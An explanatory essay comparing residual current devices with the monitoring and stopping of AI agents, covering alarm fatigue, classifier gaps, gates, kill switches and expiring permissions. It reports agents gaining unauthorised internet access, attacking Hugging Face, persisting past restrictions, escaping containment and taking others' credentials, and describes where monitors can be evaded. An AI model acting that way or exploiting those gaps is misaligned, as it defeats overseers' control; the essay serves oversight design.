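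The search found the known incidents again, which shows that it could detect such cases but not how many others it missed. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts relied on an AI agent to find the runs that might have had internet access. The agent overlooked some of them, including the run with the fourth incident.

Machine review at this level of detail is also expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts and a large collection of messages to one another.

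### What people do with frequent alarms

By default, Claude Code used to ask users to approve each command or file change. Users accepted 93 per cent of these requests according to Anthropic's first account of auto mode, and 97 per cent according to its August 2026 account. Most of the requests were harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users had stopped reading them.

An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and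 its rate did not fall as sessions grew longer.

The decline within sessions is strong evidence of alarm fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention as alarms become more frequent. The comparison with auto mode is weaker, partly because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for auto mode in this experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent.

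People seem to pay more attention to rarer, more substantial questions. Users reject 39 per cent of Claude's plans for whole jobs, compared with 3 per cent of its individual permission requests, though some of the plans may have been rejected because they were poor.

Many users turn off approval requests. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any program in a general-purpose programming language, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users at OpenAI had also approved in advance every command that starts with "python". Minnesota's inspectors similarly allowed air conditioners to run on breakers without GFCI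 protection.

Specialist reviewers also dismiss alarms that turn out to be true. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this problem in the company's checks on training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards. Automated monitors flagged environments as broken or open to cheating, and a person then decided whether each flag was right. Reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

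By spring 2026, new environments were arriving faster than Anthropic could check them. The company froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments then in use. It has since begun to tighten the criteria for dismissing a flag. The account does not give the number of wrong dismissals or show that fatigue caused them, though the growing backlog probably contributed.

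Frequent alarms can also lead an organisation to leave out a monitor entirely. Anthropic does not use auto mode or its cybersecurity classifiers in tests of hacking ability, because both would flag too much. In these tests, the model has to break into a practice target, so its permitted work looks like an attack. When Anthropic later ran the cybersecurity classifiers on transcripts of three of the incidents, they flagged more than 40 per cent of the model's turns in each. The classifiers would have stopped all three runs, along with the tests that went as planned.

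### Which electrical remedies carry over

Dividing appliances among several RCDs prevents unwanted trips, but dividing agents among several monitors does not reduce the number of false alarms. Ten identical monitors that each check 100,000 of the million daily actions still raise about 1,000 false alarms in total. With separate monitors, though, each false alarm interrupts only one job.

Narrowing what a monitor must judge is more effective. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. A reviewing agent checked the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. OpenAI therefore advises users to choose sandbox limits that reduce the number of reviews.

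If the monitor checked the same proportion of actions at the company with a million actions a day, it would check 72,000. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would then produce 72 false alarms a day instead of 1,000. Precision would rise from 0.9 to 11 per cent if all ten violations were among the actions checked.

That condition often fails. Auto mode's classifier does not check an agent's edits to files inside the project folder. Ji and colleagues found that such edits made up 36.8 per cent of the actions that changed something in their test. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file that recorded the system's state. With these unchecked edits included, auto mode missed 81 per cent of the dangerous actions. Anthropic exempts the edits because users can review them later through version control, which keeps earlier copies of each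 file.

A per-task allowlist removes the cause of false alarms, just as a filter that leaks less current does for an RCD. AgentSpy's operators can add a package library to the list for a task that needs it without changing the rule for other tasks. This works well when someone knows in advance which hosts or files the task requires.

Exceptions that depend on judgement are riskier. Auto mode has instructions not to block the intended activities of a capture-the-flag exercise, a practice attack in which the model must retrieve a hidden piece of text. In Anthropic's tests, auto mode would have blocked only 7 per cent of the model's actions in one of the incidents, compared with 55 and 66 per cent in two others. Anthropic suggests that this exception may explain the low figure, because the attack looked unusually like a normal exercise.

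Another remedy is a better sensor, like the American GFCIs that tolerate more high-frequency leakage. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, Anthropic gave the classifier more information, including whether a code repository is public or private. Sending code to a public repository could be a leak even if sending it to the team's private one is routine. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic does not report how the false-alarm rate changed, so some of the improvement may have come from flagging more actions overall.

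Tiered responses transfer best to AI agents because they make false alarms both rarer and less disruptive. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer, so a false alarm usually means one extra attempt. Some actions call for a firmer response. The classifier is instructed never to approve sending secrets outside the company, and a user who wants to send them must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

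OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a more disruptive response for software built on its models. If the monitor stops a conversation, it generally cannot be resumed, so a false alarm can lose the whole job. That response is justified only if false alarms are rare or the possible harm is severe. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several layers of checks that OpenAI uses internally before a person responds, starting with probes of the model's internal activity, followed by a reviewing model and an investigating agent.

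In auto mode, the system blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so the second stage removes false alarms but adds misses. With two RCDs in series, by contrast, either one can cut the power, so the second catches faults that the first misses but adds unwanted trips of its own.

Auto mode also counts its denials. After three in a row or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and asks the user to take over. Twenty denials might mean that the agent keeps trying to get around its restrictions, but at a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, 5,000 harmless actions would also produce 20 denials on average. A long enough job can therefore reach the session limit without any violation, just as five appliances without faults can together leak enough current to trip an RCD.

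## How the contacts open, and how often they fail to

When an RCD's sensor detects a residual current above the trip level, a magnet, a latch and a spring have to open the contacts. These parts may not have moved for years. In surveys of installed devices in Denmark, Britain and the United States, the share that did not work ranged from under 4 per cent to 14 per cent.

### From a weak signal to an open switch

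The ring of a 30 mA device delivers a fraction of a milliwatt. Over one half-cycle of the European mains, or 10 milliseconds, that adds up to less than 10 microjoules, which is about the energy needed to lift a one-gram weight by a millimetre and far too little to force apart contacts built to carry 40 A.

The person who switches the device on supplies the energy that later opens the contacts. Raising the lever closes the contacts and loads a strong spring, which a latch then holds. The signal from the ring only has to release the latch.

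In the release Siemens describes, a permanent magnet holds a small iron plate, called the armature, against two metal poles, while a light spring pulls the armature the other way. With no fault, the magnet is stronger than the spring. One of the poles carries a winding connected to the coil on the ring. When a residual current flows, the coil's signal creates a second magnetic field in this winding. Because the current alternates, this field adds to the magnet's hold in one half of each cycle and opposes it in the other. If the field is strong enough, it cancels the hold during the opposing half, and the light spring pulls the armature away. This releases the latch, and the strong spring opens the contacts.

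A mechanism that works with so little force is sensitive to dirt and friction. According to the Danish Safety Technology Authority's *Field test of installed residual current devices in Denmark* (2009), dirt in the release could raise the trip current or cause unwanted trips, until manufacturers began to assemble it in clean rooms. Some makers also used oil that hardened with age and slowed or blocked the latch.

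### What happens when the neutral breaks

A device of this kind runs only on the residual current and the loaded spring. The Electrical Installation Guide calls it voltage-independent. In a voltage-dependent device, an electronic circuit measures the signal from the ring and triggers the switch to open. Both the circuit and the switch run on mains power and need at least 50 volts.

The difference matters when the neutral wire breaks between the supply and the RCD. The lights and heater stop, as if the power were off, but the live wire is still at 230 volts to earth. The appliances connect it to the neutral on the house side of the break, so that part of the neutral can become live too. Someone who opens the heater to find the fault and touches a terminal may still get the 230 mA shock described in the earlier examples.

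If the neutral supplying the device breaks, a voltage-independent device still trips on a residual current, but a voltage-dependent one does not. Its electronics normally draw their power from between live and neutral, so the break cuts off their supply. Some manufacturers add an earth connection that either powers the electronics when the neutral is missing or makes the device trip.

Another design, common in plug-in units and appliance leads, uses an electromagnet to hold the contacts closed. When the supply fails, the electromagnet lets go and the contacts open.

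| Design | If the neutral breaks upstream | If the mains fails completely |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage-independent | Stays closed but can still trip | Stays closed |
| Voltage-dependent, with a mechanical latch | Stays closed and cannot trip, unless it has an earth connection | Stays closed |
| Voltage-dependent, held closed by an electromagnet | Opens | Opens |

According to Siemens, Germany and most other European countries approve only voltage-independent devices for alternating and pulsating residual currents. The Siemens sales brochure *Magnetotermici differenziali 5SV1* includes Italy among them. Type B devices combine voltage-independent and voltage-dependent designs, since only their direct-current sensor needs mains power. American GFCIs are electronic.

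No common design is fail-safe against every fault. If the permanent magnet in a voltage-independent device lost its strength, the armature would come away and the power would go off, which is a safe failure. If a wire in the coil broke, no signal could reach the release, and the device would stay closed during a shock. Hardened oil and welded contacts have the same result. The electromagnet design opens safely when its supply fails, but faulty electronics could keep the electromagnet switched on. (In software the words have the opposite sense: a monitor that "fails closed" blocks every action when it breaks.)

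### Why a tripped device stays off

After a trip, the contacts stay open until someone raises the lever. An automatic reset could not rely on the ring to decide when to close them. Opening the contacts stops all the current, so the residual current falls to zero even if the fault remains. A device that reclosed on that reading would repeatedly shock a person who was still touching the live part. Manual reset gives someone a chance to look for the cause first, though it does not make them do so.

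Owners of unattended equipment may want automatic reset because a surge from distant lightning can switch off a freezer or a pump when nobody is there to restore the power. *Automatic rearmament business continuity and reduction of economic damage*, a page from Gewiss, which makes such systems, recommends them especially for old installations and places with frequent lightning. A safe automatic reset has to check the circuit for leakage before it restores the full voltage.

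Even when the wiring is sound, a saw that restarts when the power returns can injure someone clearing a jam. Leads for power tools therefore often contain the electromagnet design, which stays off after a power cut until someone resets it. A mechanical latch is better for a freezer, because the contacts stay closed through the cut and the freezer restarts by itself.

### What the test button proves

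Every RCD has a test button. Pressing it sends a small current through a resistor and around the outside of the ring, so the outgoing and returning currents through it no longer match. If the switch opens, the sensor, release, latch and contacts all work at that current.

The test button uses a current well above the rated one, which the Danish authority puts at 70 to 75 mA for a 30 mA device. An RCD whose trip current has drifted up to 60 mA therefore passes the test, although a current of that size can endanger the heart. The button also does not measure the trip time. Its current is purely alternating, so it cannot show whether a Type A device still responds to pulsating current.

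The Danish field test shows how many faulty RCDs the test button fails to detect. Staff of two electricity companies tested RCDs, mostly in homes, when they visited to replace or maintain meters. They were told not to operate a device beforehand, so that the first measurement would show how it responded after its usual period of disuse. They passed 30 mA through each pole in turn, recorded the trip times, and pressed the test button last. A device failed if any trip time exceeded 300 milliseconds.

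The authority has both results for 942 devices:

| | Button trips the device | Button does not trip it |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the other tests | 869 | 9 |
| Failed the other tests | 39 | 25 |

Of the 64 devices that failed at 30 mA, 39 still tripped when the tester pressed the button. The authority concludes that the button gives users far too positive an idea of their protection. This is true for small currents, such as 50 mA through someone with dry skin. But many of the 39 would probably still have tripped at 230 mA, about three times the button's test current, although nobody measured how quickly.

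The nine devices in the top right corner protected people normally but did not respond to the test button. All were made for three live wires, and their test circuit connects to only one of them. Seven were in installations with one or two live wires, where the electrician had probably left the terminal for that wire unused.

### Three surveys of installed devices

The Danish survey covered 966 RCDs, of which 69, or 7.1 per cent, were faulty. Among the older Type AC devices, 10.9 per cent were faulty, compared with 2.0 per cent of Type A devices. Denmark stopped allowing Type AC in new household installations in 1994, so the authority assumed that those devices were at least ten years old and attributed the difference mainly to ageing. But the survey cannot separate the effects of age and design, and the authority's account of clean rooms and better latches suggests that the newer devices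 may also have been better made.

*RCDs put to the test* (2007) reports on 607 RCDs in British social housing, which the engineering firm ERA Technology tested for the Electrical Safety Council, a charity. More than 96 per cent worked, which leaves at most 24 failures. Residents or others had deliberately bypassed six of these to stop unwanted trips, so false alarms led to at least a quarter of the failures. In the rest, ERA found foreign material inside the device, misaligned parts and contacts welded together.

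In the largest survey, the American one, home inspectors tested 2,680 GFCIs in 1,090 homes around ten cities (NEMA, *GFCI Field Test Survey Report*, 2001). They pressed the test button and, for sockets, checked whether a plugged-in lamp went out. They did not measure trip current or time.

| Survey | Devices | Test | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 966 | Trip time at 30 mA, then test button | 7.1% |
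| Britain | 607 | Working or not | Under 4% |
| United States, sockets | 2,527 | Test button and lamp | 8.3% |
| United States, breakers | 153 | Test button | 14.4% |

The rates are not directly comparable. When tested with the button alone, 34 of the 942 Danish devices failed (3.6 per cent), which is close to the British figure. The American rate for sockets includes faulty wiring. Electricians sent 90 of the 211 failed sockets to a laboratory, where 56 per cent worked once correctly wired. If the other failed sockets were similar, only about 3.7 per cent of all the sockets were themselves defective. These figures give no sign that electronic sockets fail more often than electromechanical RCDs. The American breakers did worse, and none of the nine that reached the laboratory worked, but the sample was small.

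A common wiring mistake is to connect the supply to the terminals meant for other sockets further along the circuit. Pressing the test button then trips the device, but the socket stays live. In 51 of the failures, the GFCI tripped and the lamp stayed lit.

Only 15 of the 233 faulty GFCIs in the American results tripped and then could not be reset, which left the user without electricity but safe. The other 218 kept supplying power without the expected protection.

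### Damp, surges and age

*Ground-Fault Circuit-Interrupters (GFCIs)* (2001), a paper by engineers at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, names surges and corrosion as the main causes of failure in the American survey. The evidence is stronger for corrosion. In *Analysis of GFCI Data* (2004), Greene, also at the Commission, reanalysed the survey's results for sockets, estimating the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The odds of failure were 1.57 times as high in humid cities as in dry ones, and 2.44 times as high outdoors as in bathrooms. Cities with frequent lightning had odds only 1.08 times as high as the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. This does not rule out surges, which also have other sources.

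Outdoor sockets, where people often stand on wet ground, had the highest failure rate of any known location, at 20.3 per cent. The rate in kitchens was 3.8 per cent.

The odds of failure also rose by about 4 per cent with each year of a home's age. Among sockets in homes less than two years old, 2.9 per cent failed, compared with 13.5 per cent in homes of 20 years or more. Greene had to use the home's age because the inspectors could not date the sockets. Some old homes contain recent GFCIs, so the true effect of a socket's age is probably larger. Greene also suspected that the true overall failure rate was higher than the one measured, since inspectors usually visit homes that are for sale, and those may be in better condition than most.

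In Denmark, 14.7 per cent of the devices in cellars failed, compared with 4.9 per cent in hallways. Dampness may not be the reason, because only 3 of the 57 devices in places that the testers described as humid were faulty, a lower rate than in dry places. The devices in cellars may also have been older, or exposed to more dust or lower temperatures.

Corrosive gases can also damage the release in some buildings. Siemens lists chlorine at indoor swimming pools, ammonia on farms and sulphur dioxide in industry, all of which combine with moisture to corrode the release's metal surfaces. The company sells an RCD that gently heats the release to keep moisture from condensing on it. The heater needs mains power, but the trip mechanism does not.

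### Does regular testing help?

Pressing the button might keep the mechanism from seizing, and it might reveal that a device needs replacing. The Danish survey offers some evidence for both. Six devices were too slow on the first one or two trips but passed the remaining measurements, so the authority thinks they would probably have worked if their owners had tested them regularly. Pressing the button also identified 25 of the other 58 faulty devices.

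If every owner had pressed the button regularly and replaced any device that did not respond, the six slow devices would have worked and new ones would have replaced the 25. On these figures, that would have left 33 faulty devices out of 942, roughly halving the fault rate from 6.8 per cent to 3.5 per cent.

The British survey suggests a larger benefit from testing, since the Council says the button would have revealed most, if not all, of the failures. Its announcement does not give the trip current or time that counted as working, so the survey may have missed devices with a raised trip current, which the button also fails to detect. Neither survey compared owners who tested their devices with owners who did not, so the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

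Few people do the test. The Council recommends doing it every three months and Siemens at least every six months, but the overwhelming majority of the British householders said they had never done it. In CPSC's *Consumer Opinion Forum, Survey #2*, 31 per cent of respondents with GFCI sockets were not sure how to do it.

CPSC's engineers therefore argued in 2001 that a GFCI should supply power only when it can also protect, and that a failed one should not reset. Opponents replied that people would plug their appliances into another circuit, perhaps one with no GFCI. The engineers called this speculative, whereas GFCIs were already failing while still supplying power. They also rejected warning lights as a substitute, because people may not see a light in a distant fuse box and often misunderstand such signals.

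Since 2015, the American product standard, UL 943, has required GFCI sockets and breakers to test themselves automatically. The device repeatedly simulates a leak and checks that its electronics respond. If they do not, it must cut off the power or give a visible or audible warning. The automatic test does not open the contacts, because that would interrupt the supply each time. Owners therefore still need to press the test button to detect contacts that have welded together. NEMA's survey predates the requirement, so its failure rates may not apply to newer devices.

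### Deaths before and after RCDs became common

Deaths from electric shock have fallen steeply where RCDs have become more common. Citing regulators' statistics, ABB reports that deaths in Australia and New Zealand fell from 1.70 per million people around 2000 to 0.34 around 2020, as wiring rules required RCDs on more circuits. In the United States, deaths averaged 1,101 a year from 1971 to 1980 and 246 a year since 2011, according to NEMA (2022). Deaths involving consumer products, such as household appliances and tools, fell from 491 to 41.

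Both organisations have a commercial interest in RCDs, and neither comparison separates the effect of RCDs from other changes over the same decades, such as better insulation in appliances and more homes with earthed sockets.

American deaths that did not involve consumer products fell from 610 to 205 a year, or by 66 per cent. Household GFCIs could not have prevented many of these, such as those from contact with overhead power lines, so they provide a rough comparison. If consumer-product deaths had fallen by the same proportion, there would now be about 165 a year instead of 41. GFCIs could account for some of the difference of 124, along with anything else that improved safety faster in homes than elsewhere.

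Part of that difference may come from a change in how deaths were classified. According to ESFI, an American electrical safety foundation, consumer-product deaths dropped from 180 in 2001 to 60 in 2002. The number of homes with GFCIs rose by only 3 per cent that year, and deaths from all electrical causes barely changed, from 441 to 432. A new classification would explain the drop better than a sudden improvement in safety. From 2002 to 2020, the number of homes with GFCIs grew by 41 per cent and consumer-product deaths fell from 60 to 40.

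## Stopping an AI agent before or after it acts

The harm from an electric shock grows with the time the current flows, so an RCD can save a life by cutting the power 40 milliseconds after the shock begins. An AI agent can send out a password in less time than that. Stopping the agent afterwards limits how often it can repeat the harm, but preventing the first instance requires a check that holds the action until a person or program approves it.

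### How much gets out before the cut

Suppose an agent's computer can send 1 gigabit per second, and a monitor cuts the connection 40 milliseconds after a forbidden upload starts. The most that can leave is:

1,000,000,000 bits per second × 0.04 seconds = 40,000,000 bits = 5 megabytes

A private key takes up a few thousand bytes at most. The 3,000-byte file in the earlier example would be gone in 24 microseconds.

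Slowing the connection would be impractical. To keep a 32-byte key from leaving within 40 milliseconds, the operator would have to limit the connection to 6,400 bits per second. At that speed, a one-megabyte software package would take more than 20 minutes to download.

A late stop still limits harm that builds up over time. If an agent starts deleting 100,000 customer records at one per second, a monitor that stops it after 35 seconds saves all but 35 of them. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives 35 seconds as the longest its central stop system takes to halt a model's output after a decision to intervene. OpenAI allows its responders 30 minutes. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports a much longer delay.

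| Time before the stop | Most data that could leave at 1 gigabit per second | Records deleted at one per second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 milliseconds | 5 megabytes | 0 or 1 |
| 35 seconds | 4.4 gigabytes | 35 |
| 30 minutes | 225 gigabytes | 1,800 |
| 2.5 hours | 1,125 gigabytes | 9,000 |

The data figures are upper limits, because an agent is unlikely to use its full bandwidth for hours. But every response listed in the table would come too late to prevent the theft of a single key.

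### Gates and trips

A gate holds each action until a check allows it, while a trip lets actions proceed and stops the agent after detecting a violation. An RCD is a trip, because its sensor can detect a current only once it flows. Software has an advantage, because a monitor can examine a tool call before the harness carries it out.

A gate that reviews every action before it runs delays them all, including the harmless ones. If an agent makes 1,000 tool calls and a reviewing model takes three seconds over each, the gate adds 50 minutes to the job. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, 7.2 per cent left the sandbox. If the gate held only that share of the agent's calls, it would review 72 of them and add less than four minutes. A person who took two minutes over each of those 72 would add almost two and a half hours.

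It therefore makes sense to use gates, which stop an agent before it acts, for actions that nobody can undo, such as payments, deletions and sent messages, and to rely on trips, which stop it afterwards, for the rest. Partnership on AI would also consider the stakes and how much freedom the agent's tools and memory give it.

The line between reversible and irreversible actions is less clear in practice, because an edit to a file is reversible only until another program reads the file and acts on it. Gates also check one request at a time, so they can miss a problem that only appears across several steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model whose steps each looked acceptable but together led to something its users would not have approved. OpenAI responded with a monitor that follows the entire trajectory and can pause the session, so it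 works as a tripwire for actions that have passed the gates.

### Five switches

Operators have at least five ways to stop an agent.

| Switch | What it stops | Delay | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse egress by default | Connections to any unlisted host | Almost none | A running agent, and any damage inside the sandbox |
| Hold a tool call for a verdict | That one action | Seconds for a model, minutes or more for a person | The effects of earlier calls |
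| End the run | Everything the agent would have requested next | Seconds after the decision | Half-finished work and programs already running |
| Withdraw credentials | Use of the agent's accounts, even by programs running elsewhere | Until the service next checks the credential | Copied data, and any credentials the operator did not issue |
| Stop the whole fleet | Every agent of a kind, including those no monitor has flagged | Minutes to hours | All of the above, plus idle legitimate work |

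The easiest way to stop an agent before it acts is to block outbound traffic by default. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic unless a rule permits it, and asks outside testers to allow a connection only to the model. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes a further safeguard that the cybersecurity company uses for its own agents. A proxy inserts passwords and keys into requests as they leave, so the agent never holds a secret it could leak.

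A refused connection leaves nothing half-sent, but the agent is still running and can look for another way out. Earlier OpenAI models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but the long-running model kept trying for an hour and got through. Repeated refusals are therefore worth treating as a warning, and CrowdStrike flags an agent for review if it keeps hitting its volume or spending limits.

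CrowdStrike holds tool calls with a hook, a piece of code that intercepts every shell command before it runs and that the agent cannot switch off. The hook can allow the command, allow and log it, deny it, or ask a person. Commands that install system packages, delete large folders or loosen the sandbox go to a person, who can approve the command once, approve it for the rest of the run, or refuse it. CrowdStrike acknowledges that the hook recognises dangerous commands by their pattern, so an unfamiliar wording could get past it.

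Ending the run stops the model, but not necessarily what the model has started. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report from a Chinese news site, describes how OpenAI's system ends a run. The monitor sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and rejects the request. A program the agent launched earlier does not need the model, so this rejection alone would not stop it. The hourly script in the earlier scheduler example would keep running until someone found it.

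Stopping an agent can also leave a task half done. Suppose an agent pays a supplier through a bank and then records the payment in the company's accounts. If the stop falls between the two steps, the accounts show an unpaid bill, and the next agent may pay it again. A single database can cancel a change that was interrupted halfway, but a bank and an accounting program have no shared way to do this, so someone has to work out from the system-level record how far the agent got.

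Withdrawing an agent's credentials also blocks programs that would keep running after the model is stopped, such as a script on another computer, because they too need a valid password or token (a temporary electronic pass). The delay depends on how often each service checks credentials. Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection* says that tokens for Elastic's software stop working the next time they are validated. In Okta's identity management software, disabling an agent prevents it from getting new tokens, but existing tokens stay valid until they expire unless an administrator also revokes them.

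An operator can revoke only the credentials it issued. In one incident in Anthropic's tests, Claude obtained another company's credentials, and only that company could cancel them. Revocation can also be too broad. GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026) notes that the code-hosting service's emergency controls used to apply to all of a user's credentials at once. Administrators can now revoke one type and leave the others working.

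Stopping a fleet makes sense when many agents share the same weakness. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, 2026, the day its review found signs of unexpected internet access, although the earliest of those incidents dated from April. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that engineers then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume, and that this greatly disrupted research. Governments can also stop models, but more slowly. The European Commission has been able to order a general-purpose model withdrawn from the EU market since August 2, according to The Next Web (2026).

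None of the five can take back what an agent has already sent out. OpenAI's long-running model published a result on a public site without permission. The company quickly closed the post, but other people had already read it, and six later record-breaking entries in the same contest cite it. Fortune (2026) reports that a software package Claude published during one of Anthropic's tests was online for about an hour, and that 15 real systems installed it in that time.

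### Who decides to stop

Anthropic's newest rule for its internal cybersecurity evaluations combines a gate and a trip, both operated by software. A classifier checks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Auto mode, by contrast, lets the agent try something else after a block. The stricter rule suits evaluations because a false alarm there ends one test run out of thousands, whereas a programmer using auto mode would lose an afternoon's work. Anthropic has also put a similar classifier into its higher-risk training environments, with a change to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. If being caught lowers a model's training score, the model can raise its score either by behaving well or by evading the classifier.

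OpenAI's published rule depends on people. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting suspicious activity, and responders then have another 30 minutes to establish that a severe alert is false. If they can't, they must pause the activity. The agent in the earlier example could delete 3,600 records in the hour these two periods allow.

The rule rightly calls for a stop when there is doubt, but someone still has to answer the page and pause the activity. CrowdStrike's approval requests work better when nobody responds, because the software automatically refuses the action if no operator answers in time.

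An hour may be fast enough for an attack that develops over several days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Engineers had since improved those monitors using what they learned from the incident, so the monitors might give less warning of a new kind of attack.

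OpenAI says it aims for fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases, and in September it told two members of the US Congress that it was building this. By November, according to 凤凰网, the monitoring model could raise an alert or pause a job directly, depending on the risk. OpenAI estimates that monitoring at this level adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the activity it covers.

Commercial products mostly leave the decision to a person. *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, a product manual from the Salesforce-owned company MuleSoft, describes two separate parts. One examines an agent's traffic to its model and flags warning signs such as leaked personal data. The other blocks the agent's identity, but only after an administrator has reviewed the flags and chosen to quarantine it. MuleSoft says this is a strength because the administrator has the context to make a precise decision.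 Human review avoids needless shutdowns, but it also means that how quickly an agent is stopped depends more on how soon the administrator reviews the flags than on how fast the block takes effect. By default, the product waits an hour before repeating an alert about the same agent and problem.

The block also works only at model connections where the customer has installed it, so an agent with another route to a model would keep running. Okta's switch is manual too, and administrators have to separately disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that authorises it. Okta plans automatic triggers but had not released any when it wrote its support page.

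In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States published joint advice on AI agents. The advice, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), recommends human approval before system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The advice also recommends rules that automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, which is a milder response than shutting it down.

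Another recommendation is that agents should stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. This helps with honest mistakes, but it relies on the agent to recognise its own uncertainty, so it cannot replace a switch outside the agent.

### Permission that expires

A switch that needs a stop command fails if the monitor crashes, because the command never arrives. Some plug-in RCDs avoid the equivalent problem by using an electromagnet to hold their contacts closed, so the contacts open when the supply is lost. The software equivalent is a permission that expires unless the monitor keeps renewing it.

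Suppose each permission lasts L seconds and the monitor renews it every r seconds. If the monitor stops renewing, for whatever reason, the agent has at most L seconds left. It has at least L − r, because the last renewal was no more than r seconds earlier. With L = 30 and r = 10:

- the agent stops within 30 seconds of the last renewal
- a monitor failure of less than 20 seconds stops nobody

Shortening L to 12 seconds would stop an agent sooner, but a failure of just over two seconds could then halt every agent the monitor supervises. This is similar to choosing between an ordinary RCD and a short-delay model that ignores brief surges.

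Control Room works in much this way. If it breaks down, or someone turns it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests for model output until the service returns. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because part of the system keeps a temporary copy of each permission, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. Control Room covers all of the company's frontier research but not the models that the public uses, which OpenAI says it can shut down in an emergency by other means.

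The same principle can apply to credentials and hardware. The Five Eyes agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete, so that a forgotten script eventually loses its access. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, for AI chips that would run only with a valid authorisation. Withholding authorisation would cut off the computing power itself. The institute says that current versions would need to be made harder to bypass, and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate.

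Expiring permissions do not protect against a monitor that keeps renewing them without checking anything, just as faulty electronics can hold an RCD's electromagnet on. Renewal should therefore require evidence that the monitor is working, such as a sign that it has just processed the latest events in the system-level record. There should also be evidence that the settings have loaded. CrowdStrike's sandbox does not start if its configuration fails to load, because an empty configuration might permit everything.

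### Manual resets and test violations

A stopped agent produces no more unexplained effects, so an absence of alerts after a stop does not mean that the fault has gone. An RCD has the same limitation, which is why a person has to switch it back on. Software that restarted an agent as soon as the alerts stopped would put it back in the same situation with the same instructions.

Products and laboratories differ in who can restart a stopped agent. MuleSoft's quarantine lasts until an administrator restores the agent's access. When OpenAI's monitor pauses a long-running session, the user reviews it and can continue the work if the alarm was false. This is convenient, but the user wants the job finished, and users of coding agents approve nearly everything they are shown. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

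People can also restart too soon. In July 2026 OpenAI rebuilt a shared service that its agents had misused and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations before it understood the full problem. Agents had regained internet access through the same service by July 8, the day the company finished rebuilding it.

The counterpart of an RCD's test button is a deliberate, harmless violation by the operator. A test program inside the sandbox could try to contact the operator's own decoy host. A complete test would confirm that the monitor detected the attempt, that the stop took effect and that no further events appeared in the system-level record. It would also measure the time between the attempt and the last event.

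Most of the tests that companies describe cover the barrier or the detector. Anthropic asks its partners to have the model itself look for weaknesses in the sandbox before an evaluation begins, first by reading the configuration and then by trying to escape. The model has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds, and the trial ideally takes place inside a second sandbox with no internet access. OpenAI is automating simulated attacks on its network boundaries. It also recreated situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. The company judged all the missed actions to be of low severity.

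Such tests can pass while the switch is broken, just as the automatic self-test in an American GFCI cannot detect contacts that have welded together. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed during an escape in September. Only a drill that actually stops a run can reveal this kind of fault beforehand. The drills should also include violations of different sizes, because a monitor that has become too insensitive could still catch the blatant ones. An RCD that has become too insensitive can pass its test-button check for the same reason.

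### Agents that are dangerous to stop

Stopping an agent can itself cause harm. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that such a switch could disrupt daily operations around the world, and that organisations need a plan for it. For example, if a monitor detects a suspicious connection and halts an agent that dispatches ambulances, emergency calls keep coming with nobody to dispatch them. Expiring permissions make this worse, because one failure in the monitor could stop every such agent in the country at once.

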